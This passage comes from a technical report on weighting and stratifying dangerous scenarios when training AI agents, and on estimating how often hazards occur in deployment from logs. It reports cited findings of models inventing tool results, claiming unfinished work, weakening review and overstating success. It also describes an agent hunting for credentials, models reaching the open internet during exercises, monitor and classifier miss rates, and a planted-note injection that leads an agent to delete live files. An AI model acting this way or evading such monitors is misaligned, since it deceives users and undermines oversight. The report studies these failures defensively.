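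PPO's policy ratio corrects for the policy that produced the data and limits how far the new policy moves. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) separates these two functions. Mix weights serve only the first, but newer methods make the two easy to confuse. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed clipping range with a cap equal to the batch's effective sample size as a fraction of the batch size, so old or mismatched data get less influence. This worked well for policy ratios. When an eight-billion-parameter model generated its rollouts at reduced numerical precision, standard GRPO ended up below the untrained model on all five benchmarks, while the new method stayed above it. But if a trainer multiplied the mix weights into the ratios first, the cap could erase them. In the example with a weight of 30, the other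 tasks have a weight of 0.71 and the cap would be about 0.11, so every task would get the same weight.

The optimiser can also undo the weights. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so multiplying every gradient by the same number has almost no effect. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) shows that this makes Adam partly insensitive to task weights, unlike plain gradient descent.

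Mix weights mostly keep their effect because live and stale folders share parameters. The trainer sums their weighted gradients before Adam normalises the total, which preserves the ratio between them. If a developer trained on live folders alone for a long time, Adam would adapt to their small gradients and take steps nearly as large as if the weight were 1. Using a separate Adam optimiser for each stratum would have the same effect. Every batch should therefore mix the strata.

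Even then, a correct average gradient doesn't guarantee a correct average step, because Adam divides by a number that depends on the same noisy gradients. At the natural rate, the huge gradient from a rare deletion also raises this number, so it moves the parameters less than it should. The smaller, more frequent gradients of the enriched mix reduce this distortion. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) chooses weights for fine-tuning data according to the step the optimiser will actually take. Huang and colleagues instead multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of effective sample size to batch size. For the folder weights, this would cut the learning rate by about 10%, but the cut is unnecessary because the variance of the update falls.

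### Why weights can fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a more fundamental problem, which is that the effect of importance weights can fade during training. They trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks assigned more of the ambiguous images to the heavier class. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect on the share of images classified as dogs. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random initialization.

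The weights' influence also faded when BERT, an early language model, was trained to recognise paraphrases. The predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle under the most extreme weights, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In tests on images, switching from plain gradient descent to Adam didn't prevent the fading. A penalty on large parameters preserved some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

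One of their tests resembles what a developer does with an enriched mix. They removed part of one class from the training data and used weights to compensate. The networks still favoured the class with more examples, so the weights did not reverse the effect of the changed sampling.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why weights lose their effect in networks that can fit every training example. Such a network can always reduce the usual classification loss further by becoming more confident. As its confidence grows, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes dominate the loss, and training pushes the boundary as far from them as possible. The boundary's final position depends on where these examples lie, and doubling the weight of one of them doesn't move it. Weights therefore only change how fast training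 reaches that position. For linear models, Xu, Ye and Ruan prove that the weights still determine the answer on any part of the data that the model can't separate.

Later papers differ on how general the problem is. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute it to the usual loss function, which falls exponentially as confidence grows. With a loss that falls more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the weighted standard loss. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that very wide networks end up close to the unweighted solution under a broad class of weighting schemes, including ones that change the weights during training. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to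 make the network fit its training data noticeably worse.

### Whether the folder weights would fade

The theory is fairly reassuring for an agent that meets a new folder in every task. No policy can be right about every folder named "backup_old", so the weights determine which compromise is best. When the signs are clear, the weights may well lose their effect, since the policy gradient also shrinks exponentially as an agent becomes certain of an action. This would do little harm, because the right action is the same with or without oversampling.

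This changes if the developer reuses folders. If there were only 50 live folders, each would appear about once per training step in the enriched mix, or 1,000 times in 1,000 steps. The agent could learn to recognise them by irrelevant details, such as an odd file name, and ask about only those 50. The training folders would then no longer be ambiguous to it, and its behaviour with a new "backup_old" would depend on which memorised folders it resembled. Byrd and Lipton saw something similar when they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the images in each class. No general rule could predict the wrong labels, but the networks could still memorise them, and the effect of the weights faded as before.

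Results from language models trained to translate are more encouraging. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models to translate English into Romanian, with 600,000 training sentences, and into a second language, with at least 40 million. They increased Romanian's influence either by sampling it more often or by giving it larger weights. Models trained with weights learned more slowly, and their gradients had a variance of 2.25, against 0.62 with more frequent sampling. Given enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss, so the weights had not lost their effect. One likely reason is that a sentence has many acceptable translations, so a model can't predict perfectly without memorising. The extra noise is an argument for enrichment, because it came from putting large weights on rare data, whereas an enriched mix puts small weights on data it has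 made common.

The 2026 language-model experiments by Huang, Fakoor, Mohajer Hamidi and their colleagues all concern policy ratios. They show that weights can determine whether reinforcement learning succeeds or fails, but they don't test whether a mix weight still affects an agent's choices at the end of a long training run. A developer could test this by training two copies of an agent with different weights on live folders, then giving both copies new folders named "backup_old". If the copies ask equally often when their different weights should lead to different choices, the weights have probably lost their effect.

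More passes with the same weights wouldn't fix that, but new folders might, because the agent can't have memorised them. The developer could also change the sampling, which had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Li and colleagues oversampled rare languages early in training and then returned to natural rates, which kept most of the benefit for those languages without overfitting. For an agent, this would mean ending training on the natural mix. The agent would then see a live folder only about once every four steps, so the developer would have to check that it doesn't forget the clear signs of danger.

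## Estimating how often dangerous situations occur in deployment

The mix weights in the folder example are calculated for a deployment where one folder in a thousand holds live data. The developer has to estimate this deployment rate, p, by counting dangerous situations in logs of actual use, and any error in the estimate makes the weights wrong. If the developer enters 0.003 when p is actually 0.001, the agent trains as if live folders were three times as common as they are, which is enough to make it ask about every "backup_old" folder.

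### Hazards, accidents and units

The deployment rate p is the fraction of tasks in which the agent encounters a hazard, whether or not it does any harm. Incident logs understate p because they record only accidents, which are much rarer. If the agent deletes live data in 5% of the tasks where it finds some, a log of deleted folders understates p by a factor of 20. The accident rate also falls whenever the agent improves, even if users' machines stay the same, so a developer who estimated p from accidents would give folders with live data less weight each time the agent learned to handle them better.

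The same hazard rate also gives very different numbers in different units. The table uses assumed values of one folder and 50 tool calls per task, and 500 tasks per user per year.

| Unit | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Live folders per task | 1 in 1,000 |
| Live folders per tool call | 1 in 50,000 |
| Users who have at least one live folder at risk in a year | 39% |
| Accidents per task, at a 5% error rate | 1 in 20,000 |

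The mix weight divides p by q, so both must use the same unit. If q is a share of training tasks, p must be a share of real tasks.

Published figures are often hard to convert into the share of tasks that contain a dangerous situation. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API for its study of agent autonomy and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. If such calls were spread at random over tasks of 50 calls each, about a third of tasks would contain one. If a few agents that send emails all day make most of them, the share is far lower. Anthropic can't tell how the calls are distributed, because it has no reliable way to link API calls into sessions. Sampling by call also favours long tasks, since a task with 100 calls is 20 times as likely to appear as one with five. The count also includes irreversible actions that aren't dangerous, such as sending emails that customers were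 waiting for. It omits dangerous situations in which the agent did nothing irreversible, such as when it found a live folder and left it alone.

### Why there is no single rate

A situation is a hazard only if the agent can do the harm, so p depends on which tools the operator (the company that deploys the agent) gives it. If the agent can delete files only where a backup exists, a live folder is no longer a hazard. In Anthropic's sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way.

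Human approval may do little to remove a hazard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the share fell to about 5% among those who had answered 50 or more prompts. A developer should therefore count a live folder as a hazard even if the user has to approve its deletion.

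The rate of dangerous situations also depends on users. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had set rules that allowed practically any command.

How often an agent encounters dangerous situations also depends on its own conduct. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching through configuration files for other credentials. A more restrained agent would never have reached that situation. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 oversteps the user's intent more often than its predecessor, so the older model's logs might understate how often the newer one encounters live folders. Training can change the rate in the same way, which is a reason to measure p again afterwards.

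An average over operators can hide these differences. Suppose 90% of tasks come from hobby projects, where 1 folder in 10,000 is live, and the rest come from company servers, where 9 folders in 1,000 are live. The average is about 0.001, and at that rate the agent should delete "backup_old". But on the servers, a folder with that name is live almost 2% of the time, so the agent should ask first. If the agent can tell which kind of machine it is on, the developer should treat the two settings as separate strata, each with its own p.

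### How precise the estimate must be

In the folder example, asking becomes the best action for "backup_old" when p reaches 0.0025, two and a half times the true rate. A developer who finds no live folders in the logs can use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n when there are zero events in n independent episodes. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is approximately −3. Finding no live folders in 1,200 episodes therefore gives a limit of 0.0025, which only just rules out the rate at which the agent should start asking.

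A sample of 1,200 is also too small because, at the true rate of 0.001, it has a 70% chance of containing at least one live folder. Finding even one raises the upper limit to 0.004, too high to rule out a rate of 0.0025. With 5,000 episodes, the developer can rule out 0.0025 about three times in four. These figures assume independent episodes. If all 5,000 came from 30 machines, the same few folders would turn up repeatedly and the uncertainty would be much larger.

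A small error in the estimated rate makes little difference near the switching point. If the true rate is 0.003 and the agent deletes, it loses an average of 0.2 per "backup_old" folder compared with asking. At a true rate of 0.01, it loses about 3. An overestimate can make the agent ask unnecessarily, but this loses at most 1 per folder, the penalty for a question. As with an uncertain penalty, a developer who is unsure of p should use the mean of the plausible rates. If 0.001 and 0.01 seem equally likely, the mean is 0.0055, and the agent should ask.

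### Correcting for an imperfect classifier

Reading thousands of agent logs by hand is slow, so developers usually have a language model classify them. Its sensitivity is the share of real hazards that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly passes. The share of logs it flags is

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the true rate p is 0.001 and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, it flags 0.0009 + 0.00999 of the logs, or 1.089%. This is about eleven times the true rate, because harmless folders are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the dangerous ones.

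Rogan and Gladen, who studied medical screening tests, published the standard correction in 1978. It solves the equation for p:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the correction gives 0.00089/0.89, or 0.001, which is the true rate. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the specificity can change the result greatly. If the specificity is actually 0.991 and the developer still enters 0.99, the classifier flags 0.989% of logs and the corrected rate is −0.0001, which is impossible. If the specificity is 0.988, the corrected rate is 0.0032 and the agent learns to ask.

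To measure the specificity with a standard error of 0.0005, the developer would need about 40,000 hand-checked harmless logs. A random sample of that size would also contain about 40 live folders, enough to estimate p without a classifier.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to approve or block actions in place of the user, and its measured error rates give a real example. Anthropic found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 actual tool calls by its employees, and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. A classifier with those error rates would flag nearly five times as many logs as contained live folders. The false alarm rate adds more uncertainty to the corrected rate than the miss rate does, even though it was measured on far more examples. The true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, which moves the corrected rate only between 0.0009 and 0.0012.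 Uncertainty in the false alarm rate shifts it by up to 0.0015 in either direction.

The false alarm rate is also higher per task than per action. If such a classifier reviews 50 actions in each task and its errors are independent, it raises a false alarm in 18% of harmless tasks. It also judges only the actions an agent takes, so it isn't designed to flag a case where the agent finds live data and asks before acting. To estimate the hazard rate, a developer has to have the classifier judge whether any available action would have caused serious harm.

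### Reading flagged and unflagged logs at different rates

A two-stage audit avoids having to know the classifier's error rates. The classifier sorts the logs, and people then read a large share of the flagged ones and a small random share of the rest. The estimate is

p = flagged share × hazard rate among the flagged logs read + unflagged share × hazard rate among the unflagged logs read

Out of 100,000 logs, the classifier with 0.90 sensitivity and 0.99 specificity flags 1,089, of which 90 contain live folders. It misses another 10 among the 98,911 logs it doesn't flag. If reviewers read every flagged log and 2,000 of the others, the 3,089 logs they read give an estimate about as precise as reading 17,000 logs at random. As with the mix weights, each log counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

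The unflagged logs are still the main source of uncertainty. The 2,000 sampled from them usually contain no live folder, which gives an estimate of 0.0009. Even then, by the rule of three, up to 0.15% of the unflagged logs could be hazards, so the upper limit for p is 0.0024, just below the switching point. If the sample contains one live folder, that folder counts as about 49 logs and raises the estimate to 0.0014.

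For audits, a classifier that flags too much is better than one that flags too little, because reviewers can discard false alarms but would find missed cases only by luck. The quick first stage of Claude Code's auto mode misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and falsely flags 8.5% of harmless ones, while the full system misses 17% of dangerous actions. Auditors could use a filter like the first stage and read only a sample of what it flags.

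Users' reactions can also flag dangerous situations. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) uses reasoning models to find failures from how users respond to them. For example, a user asking where their files went can reveal a hazard that no classifier had a category for, though reactions won't reveal losses that users don't notice.

An audit that doesn't sample unflagged logs gives only a minimum count of dangerous situations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a two-stage search for models that had reached the open internet during exercises. A search on that scale is good for finding cases, but estimating their rate also requires knowing how many the first stage missed.

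### What developers have published

Most published figures from real traffic count what models did, not the situations they were in. The most detailed are in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, who analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same checks on its real conversations.

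| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

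The forecast predicted the tripling of false tool results but was off by a factor of 21 on the browser trick. Over all 20 categories, it did no better on average than assuming no change. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, it beat that assumption 8 times. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which happens to be the largest overestimate the folder example allows.

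Williams and colleagues also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before their audit was likely to miss it. With about 700,000 conversations, the limit was 0.00286%, or roughly 20 cases. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%, but it assumes that a single case is enough for discovery. They assumed that reviewers would reliably notice a new type only after ten cases, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once.

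These conversations provide little evidence about deleted folders, since the study left out traffic from the API, enterprise customers and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on files and servers that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tool results for about 120,000 internal Codex tasks. When the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, another model could no longer tell real sessions from simulated ones. In a later OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

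OpenAI has also monitored its internal coding agents in use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months and tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. None reached the highest level, meant for misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. For 10 million sessions with no such alerts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of three in 10 million on the rate of this misbehaviour. If the monitor catches only half of such cases, the limit rises to six in 10 million.

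Outside the companies, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, it found severe cases of agents weakening review of their work in 1.9% of sessions and overstating their success in 1.8%. Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and a second model tried to argue against every severe finding. This second check removes false alarms but can't recover cases the judge missed.

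The estimated rate of dangerous situations depends on which sessions are counted. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined only Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. If those systems flagged one in a thousand manually approved sessions, 6.3% would mean 63 harmful sessions per million, plus any among the unflagged.

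These figures suggest that per-session rates of serious misbehaviour can range from a few per cent to less than one in a million, depending on the behaviour and the agent, so a developer is unlikely to guess the right value without counting. None of the figures can be used as p in the folder example.

### Events that nobody has seen yet

Some hazards are too rare to estimate from a sample of any practical size. A type of hazard that never appears in 700,000 logs could still occur four times in a million tasks, which is 40 times a day for an agent that handles 10 million tasks daily.

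Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from near misses. For each test query they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that seems safe may have a chance of one in a thousand. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They find that the extremes roughly follow a power law:

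−log Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

The method fits C and b to the ten highest values in the test set and extends the line to rarer queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.01. The negative logarithm of the probability falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, as queries become ten times rarer. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold step, the worst query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of about 0.05, and the worst in 100,000 has one of about 0.13.

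For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes tested, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the data. The extrapolations covered at most three orders of magnitude, and the test and deployment queries always came from the same source. Accuracy to within a factor of ten is useful as a warning, but far too coarse for an agent whose best action changes at a factor of 2.5.

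Measuring the elicitation probabilities also takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance weights to reduce the number needed. The method alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weights the sampled answers to correct for the change. It could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The paper also reports that harmless rewording of a query could change the probability by orders of magnitude, so an agent's error rate on one staged folder is a poor predictor of its error rate on others.

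Both methods measure how a model responds to a situation, but staging more live folders cannot show how often users have them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of extremely long or repetitive output under an artificial distribution of prompts. They warn that their results do not estimate how common such output is in deployment.

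Their technique can still help estimate p if a developer applies it to real logs. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Perhaps 5% of tasks delete a folder, 20% of those folders are outside version control, 1% of these are in use, and 10% of the ones in use have no backup. The product is one task in 100,000, although no single step is rarer than 1%. Each percentage has to be measured among cases that met all the earlier conditions. Multiplying overall rates would give a wrong estimate if, for example, folders in use were more likely than others to have a backup.

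Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations where failures are likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. This still requires past conversations that resemble the dangerous ones, and an agent with a new tool may face hazards that no old log contains.

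### When the rate moves or the logs are closed

Even an accurate estimate goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent traffic. Product changes can be more abrupt. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users, so permission data from June come from a different product.

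A developer can watch for such changes by reading 5,000 random logs a month and investigating if ten or more contain live folders. At a rate of 0.001, this gives a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rises to 0.0025, the check catches the change within the month 80% of the time.

Privacy rules limit what anyone can count. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy relied on Claude's classifications because its researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data. It also dropped any group of actions that involved too few customers, which protects those customers but removes the rarest hazards from the results. Anthropic's later comparison of flagged sessions covered only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Suppose a developer can't see 40% of its agent's traffic, and live folders are five times as common there. A measured rate of 0.001 would then correspond to a true rate of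 0.0026, which is enough to change the right action. Outsiders have even less data. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

The logs that are still available may also include staged dangerous situations. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest actions in its API sample were security tests, and counting these as ordinary use would inflate p, the estimated rate of dangerous situations in deployment.

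The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate, because attackers choose the situations an agent meets and repeat whatever works. For example, an attacker might plant a note in a live folder falsely saying that its files have been moved, so that the agent deletes them. Past logs could contain no such notes, and thousands could appear after one succeeds. Jones and colleagues say their forecasts don't cover adaptive adversaries.

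Tests of resistance to attack don't supply the missing rate either, because they don't measure how often attackers will try. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Treating the 720 attempts on each model as independent would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.4%. But repeated attempts at the same scenario are much alike, and with only 72 distinct scenarios, the limit is closer to 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, which were designed against an older model. For planted notes, the developer should therefore create a separate stratum and set its p to the rate of attack the agent ought to withstand, even if no attacks appear in the logs.

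## Choosing the groups of scenarios and their shares

The folder example has only two strata, live folders and stale ones. An agent that also sends email, browses the web and edits databases can do harm in many other ways, and its developer has to decide which of them get their own stratum. Every stratum needs its own deployment rate, and nobody can measure these rates if the division is very fine. A very coarse division makes the mix weights wrong, even when the overall hazard rate is right.

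### Five ways to divide dangerous situations

Severity is how much harm the worst available action would do. Losing a year of research data might carry a penalty of 200, and losing a folder of old installers a penalty of 2. Reversibility is separate from severity, since an email sent to the wrong person can't be recalled but may only be embarrassing, while deleting a whole project is a disaster unless there is a backup. If a mistake is reversible, the agent should also learn to notice and undo it, so those tasks have to continue after the mistake.

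Danger can also come from different sources. The user may ask for something harmful, such as deleting a colleague's files. The agent may read something misleading, such as a planted note saying that a live folder has been moved. Or the agent may make a mistake of its own while doing a harmless job, as in the folder example. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested the last two with OS-BLIND, a set of 300 desktop tasks in which the user's instruction is always harmless. They counted a task as a failure if the agent did harm in at least one of three attempts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, failed 82% of the tasks where the danger was in its surroundings, such as a phishing page, and 62% of those where the harm came from its own actions, such as forwarding a document that contained passwords. Agents did much better when the instructions for the same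 tasks were openly malicious. A developer who stages only malicious requests therefore leaves out the situations that agents handle worst.

When the danger becomes visible also matters. When the Claude models in this test refused a task, they nearly always did so at the first step, and rarely reconsidered later. If every staged hazard is visible from the start, the agent gets no practice at stopping halfway. Splitting up the work can also hide a danger. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet usually refused and replaced the user's instruction with the list of subtasks a coordinating model had written. The failure rate rose from 28% to 79%.

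The remaining property is ambiguity, which had more than one cause in OS-BLIND and does not explain every failure there. Some agents ran setup scripts without reading them, so they never saw the evidence; practice at reading scripts first would help. Others mistook a fake system dialog for a real one, and training on a mixture of genuine and fake dialogs would help with that. In a third group, the agent recognised a message as abusive and forwarded it anyway, which calls for a penalty on the harmful action itself.

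### Why "hazard" can't be a single stratum

Suppose four in five live folders on users' machines show a clear danger sign and the rest have an ambiguous name. The developer thinks the agent needs more practice with the ambiguous ones, so it stages four of them for every clear one. Live folders still make up 0.1% of deployment and 20% of the training mix, so if they are treated as a single stratum, their weight is 0.005.

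| Live folders | Deployment rate | Mix share | Correct weight | Effective rate with a single weight of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.08% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.02% |
| Ambiguous | 0.02% | 16% | 0.00125 | 0.08% |
| All | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005 | 0.1% |

The total is right, but the split between ambiguous and clear live folders is wrong. Ambiguous live folders count four times as much as they should, so a folder named "backup_old" appears to hold live data 0.8% of the time instead of 0.2%. This is above the 0.5% threshold, so the agent asks. Clear folders count only a quarter as much as they should, but this doesn't change the best response to them.

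The proof that weights correct the update assumed that each stratum has the same mix of scenarios in training as in deployment. If a developer changes the proportions inside a stratum, the changed parts need separate rates and weights. Live and stale folders should never share a stratum, because a single weight could not correct the ratio between them. *Accelerating Minibatch Stochastic Gradient Descent using Stratified Sampling* (Zhao and Zhang, 2014) applies a similar rule to classifiers, allowing only one class label in each group. Within each class, it groups examples that produce similar gradients, which reduces the noise of the update.

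With three levels for each of the five properties, there would be 243 strata, almost one for every task in a batch of 256. A developer can avoid this by dividing the ambiguous situations most carefully, because the weights determine which action is best in those situations. Hazards that are clear from the start can share a stratum if their penalties are similar, even if their sources differ. The developer can then vary the sources freely within that stratum to give the agent broad practice.

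### The shares that minimise noise

Once the strata are fixed, their shares determine how noisy the weighted update is. As before, let Gₛ be the average squared length of an update from stratum s. The second moment of the weighted update is

Σ pₛ²Gₛ/qₛ

Giving a stratum slightly more of the mix lowers this sum at a rate of pₛ²Gₛ/qₛ². If the rate were higher for one stratum than for another, the developer could reduce the noise by moving some tasks between them. At the best division it is therefore equal for all strata, which means that

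qₛ = pₛ√Gₛ / Σ pₜ√Gₜ

where the sum runs over all strata. Each share is proportional to the deployment rate times the typical size of an update.

This is a version of a rule for sample surveys that goes back to Neyman (1934), *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. Under that rule, more people are questioned from groups that are larger or more varied. Neyman's rule uses the spread within each group. Zhao and Zhang also use the spread, because they take a fixed number of examples from each group in every batch. A trainer that draws tasks at random from the mix should use the size of the updates instead, since the number from each group then varies by chance. The two measures usually give similar shares in reinforcement learning, where the spread of single updates is much larger than the size of their average. Fixed numbers are better when a trainer can manage them, because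 every batch then includes every group.

In the folder example, suppose updates from live folders are 200 times as large as those from stale ones, in line with the penalties. Multiplying each group's share in deployment by its relative update size gives 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 for live folders and 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 for stale ones, so live folders should get 0.2/1.199, or 17%, of the mix. The odds that a training folder is live are then 0.2 to 0.999, which is 200 times the odds in deployment. The enrichment factor equals the ratio of the update sizes because it compares odds, not shares.

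The rule roughly agrees with the mountain-car experiment. If gradients grow in proportion to penalties, the products are 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the rare episodes and 0.99 for the normal ones, so the rule gives the rare event a share of 0.91. Ciosek and Whiteson's sampler learned similar rates of 0.8 and 0.9. A share of 0.8 would raise the second moment only 8% above its minimum.

The exact share matters just as little for folders. If error rates are equal on live and stale folders, any share from 10% to 30% keeps the second moment within 9% of the minimum, and the example's 20% keeps it within 1%. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a paper from Statistics Canada, proves that compromises between natural shares and Neyman's have a similar flat region.

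This tolerance is useful because the rule requires numbers the developer doesn't have at the start. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which applies the rule to tests of machine-learning models, points out that it assumes the spread in each stratum is known. The usual workaround, described in *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), is to use a small part of the budget for a pilot that estimates the spreads, then divide the rest according to those estimates. A pilot with 100 live folders and eight rollouts each would contain about 40 deletions at an error rate of 5%. If that count were off by 50% in either direction, the rule would give a share between 12% and 20%, which is accurate enough.

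A more basic objection to the variance rule is that low noise is useful only if it improves the policy. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead chooses the mix of environments predicted to improve the policy most in the next update. The variance rule also assumes full mix weights, p/q. If the developer gives clear hazards a larger weight so that the agent learns them faster, those hazards produce larger updates, and the calculation has to use the new weights.

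### Minimum quotas and the price of a rollout

The rule can also give a stratum too few scenarios, or none. If the agent deletes only 1% of live folders but still asks about 5% of stale ones, the rule gives live folders 8% of the mix. If the agent never deletes a live folder in the pilot, the rule gives them no share at all, and the developer would not find out if the agent began deleting them again. Each stratum therefore needs a minimum share, even when the shares are fixed, though the problem is more pressing when they change with the agent's progress.

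A minimum quota for a rare stratum takes little from the rest of the mix. Suppose a planted note appears once in a million tasks and produces updates 1,000 times as large as those from stale folders. The variance rule gives it less than 0.1% of the mix, or about one task every five steps. A minimum of 1% provides two or three in every step and raises the noise from the other strata by only about 1%. But twenty such quotas would take up a fifth of the mix, so the developer can't set one for every conceivable accident.

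Wright (2016) describes exact methods for dividing a sample among strata when each stratum has a minimum and a maximum, or when the total budget is limited. For a training batch, the trainer can simply give each stratum its minimum, then assign the remaining tasks one at a time to whichever stratum reduces the variance most. *TS-Neyman* gives that reduction as w²/[k(k + 1)], where k is the number of tasks the stratum already has and, for the folders, w is the deployment rate times the update size. A batch of 256 ends up with 43 live folders and 213 stale ones.

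Some rollouts also take more compute than others. A staged live folder may need a running database and several simulated users, while a stale folder needs only some files. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026), a paper on database queries, shows that each stratum's sample size should then be divided by the square root of the compute needed per item. If a live-folder rollout takes four times as much compute as a stale one, the best share of live-folder tasks falls from 17% to 9%, though they still use about 28% of the total compute for rollouts.

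A trainer can also vary the number of rollouts per task. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, predict how often the model will solve each task in a batch, then divide a fixed number of rollouts to make the update as precise as possible. This worked better on several benchmarks than giving every task the same number of rollouts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine a related square-root rule with a minimum and a maximum for each task. Their method gives fewer rollouts to tasks that keep producing identical rewards. These would include every ambiguous folder that the agent always asks about. The agent needs more attempts at those folders, because it can only learn from a group in which it sometimes deletes, so the minimum matters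 here too.

Zhang and colleagues also address training tasks that differ from the intended use. They keep a small set of target tasks and sample more often from training tasks whose gradients would improve results on that set. This could help a developer who can't measure deployment rates for dozens of strata. But a small target set drawn from ordinary use would probably contain no live folders, so the method might remove them from training.

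### Matched benign cases

All these calculations assume that staged live folders look like real ones. In practice, a staged folder carries traces of how the developer made it. Suppose every staged live folder contains a log from the sandbox's database program, but only 2% of stale folders do. In deployment, such logs are equally common in both. During training, the log is 50 times as likely in a live folder, so even with correct mix weights, a folder that contains one appears to have a 5% chance of being live. The agent learns to ask about folders that contain a log and, more dangerously, to treat folders without one as safe.

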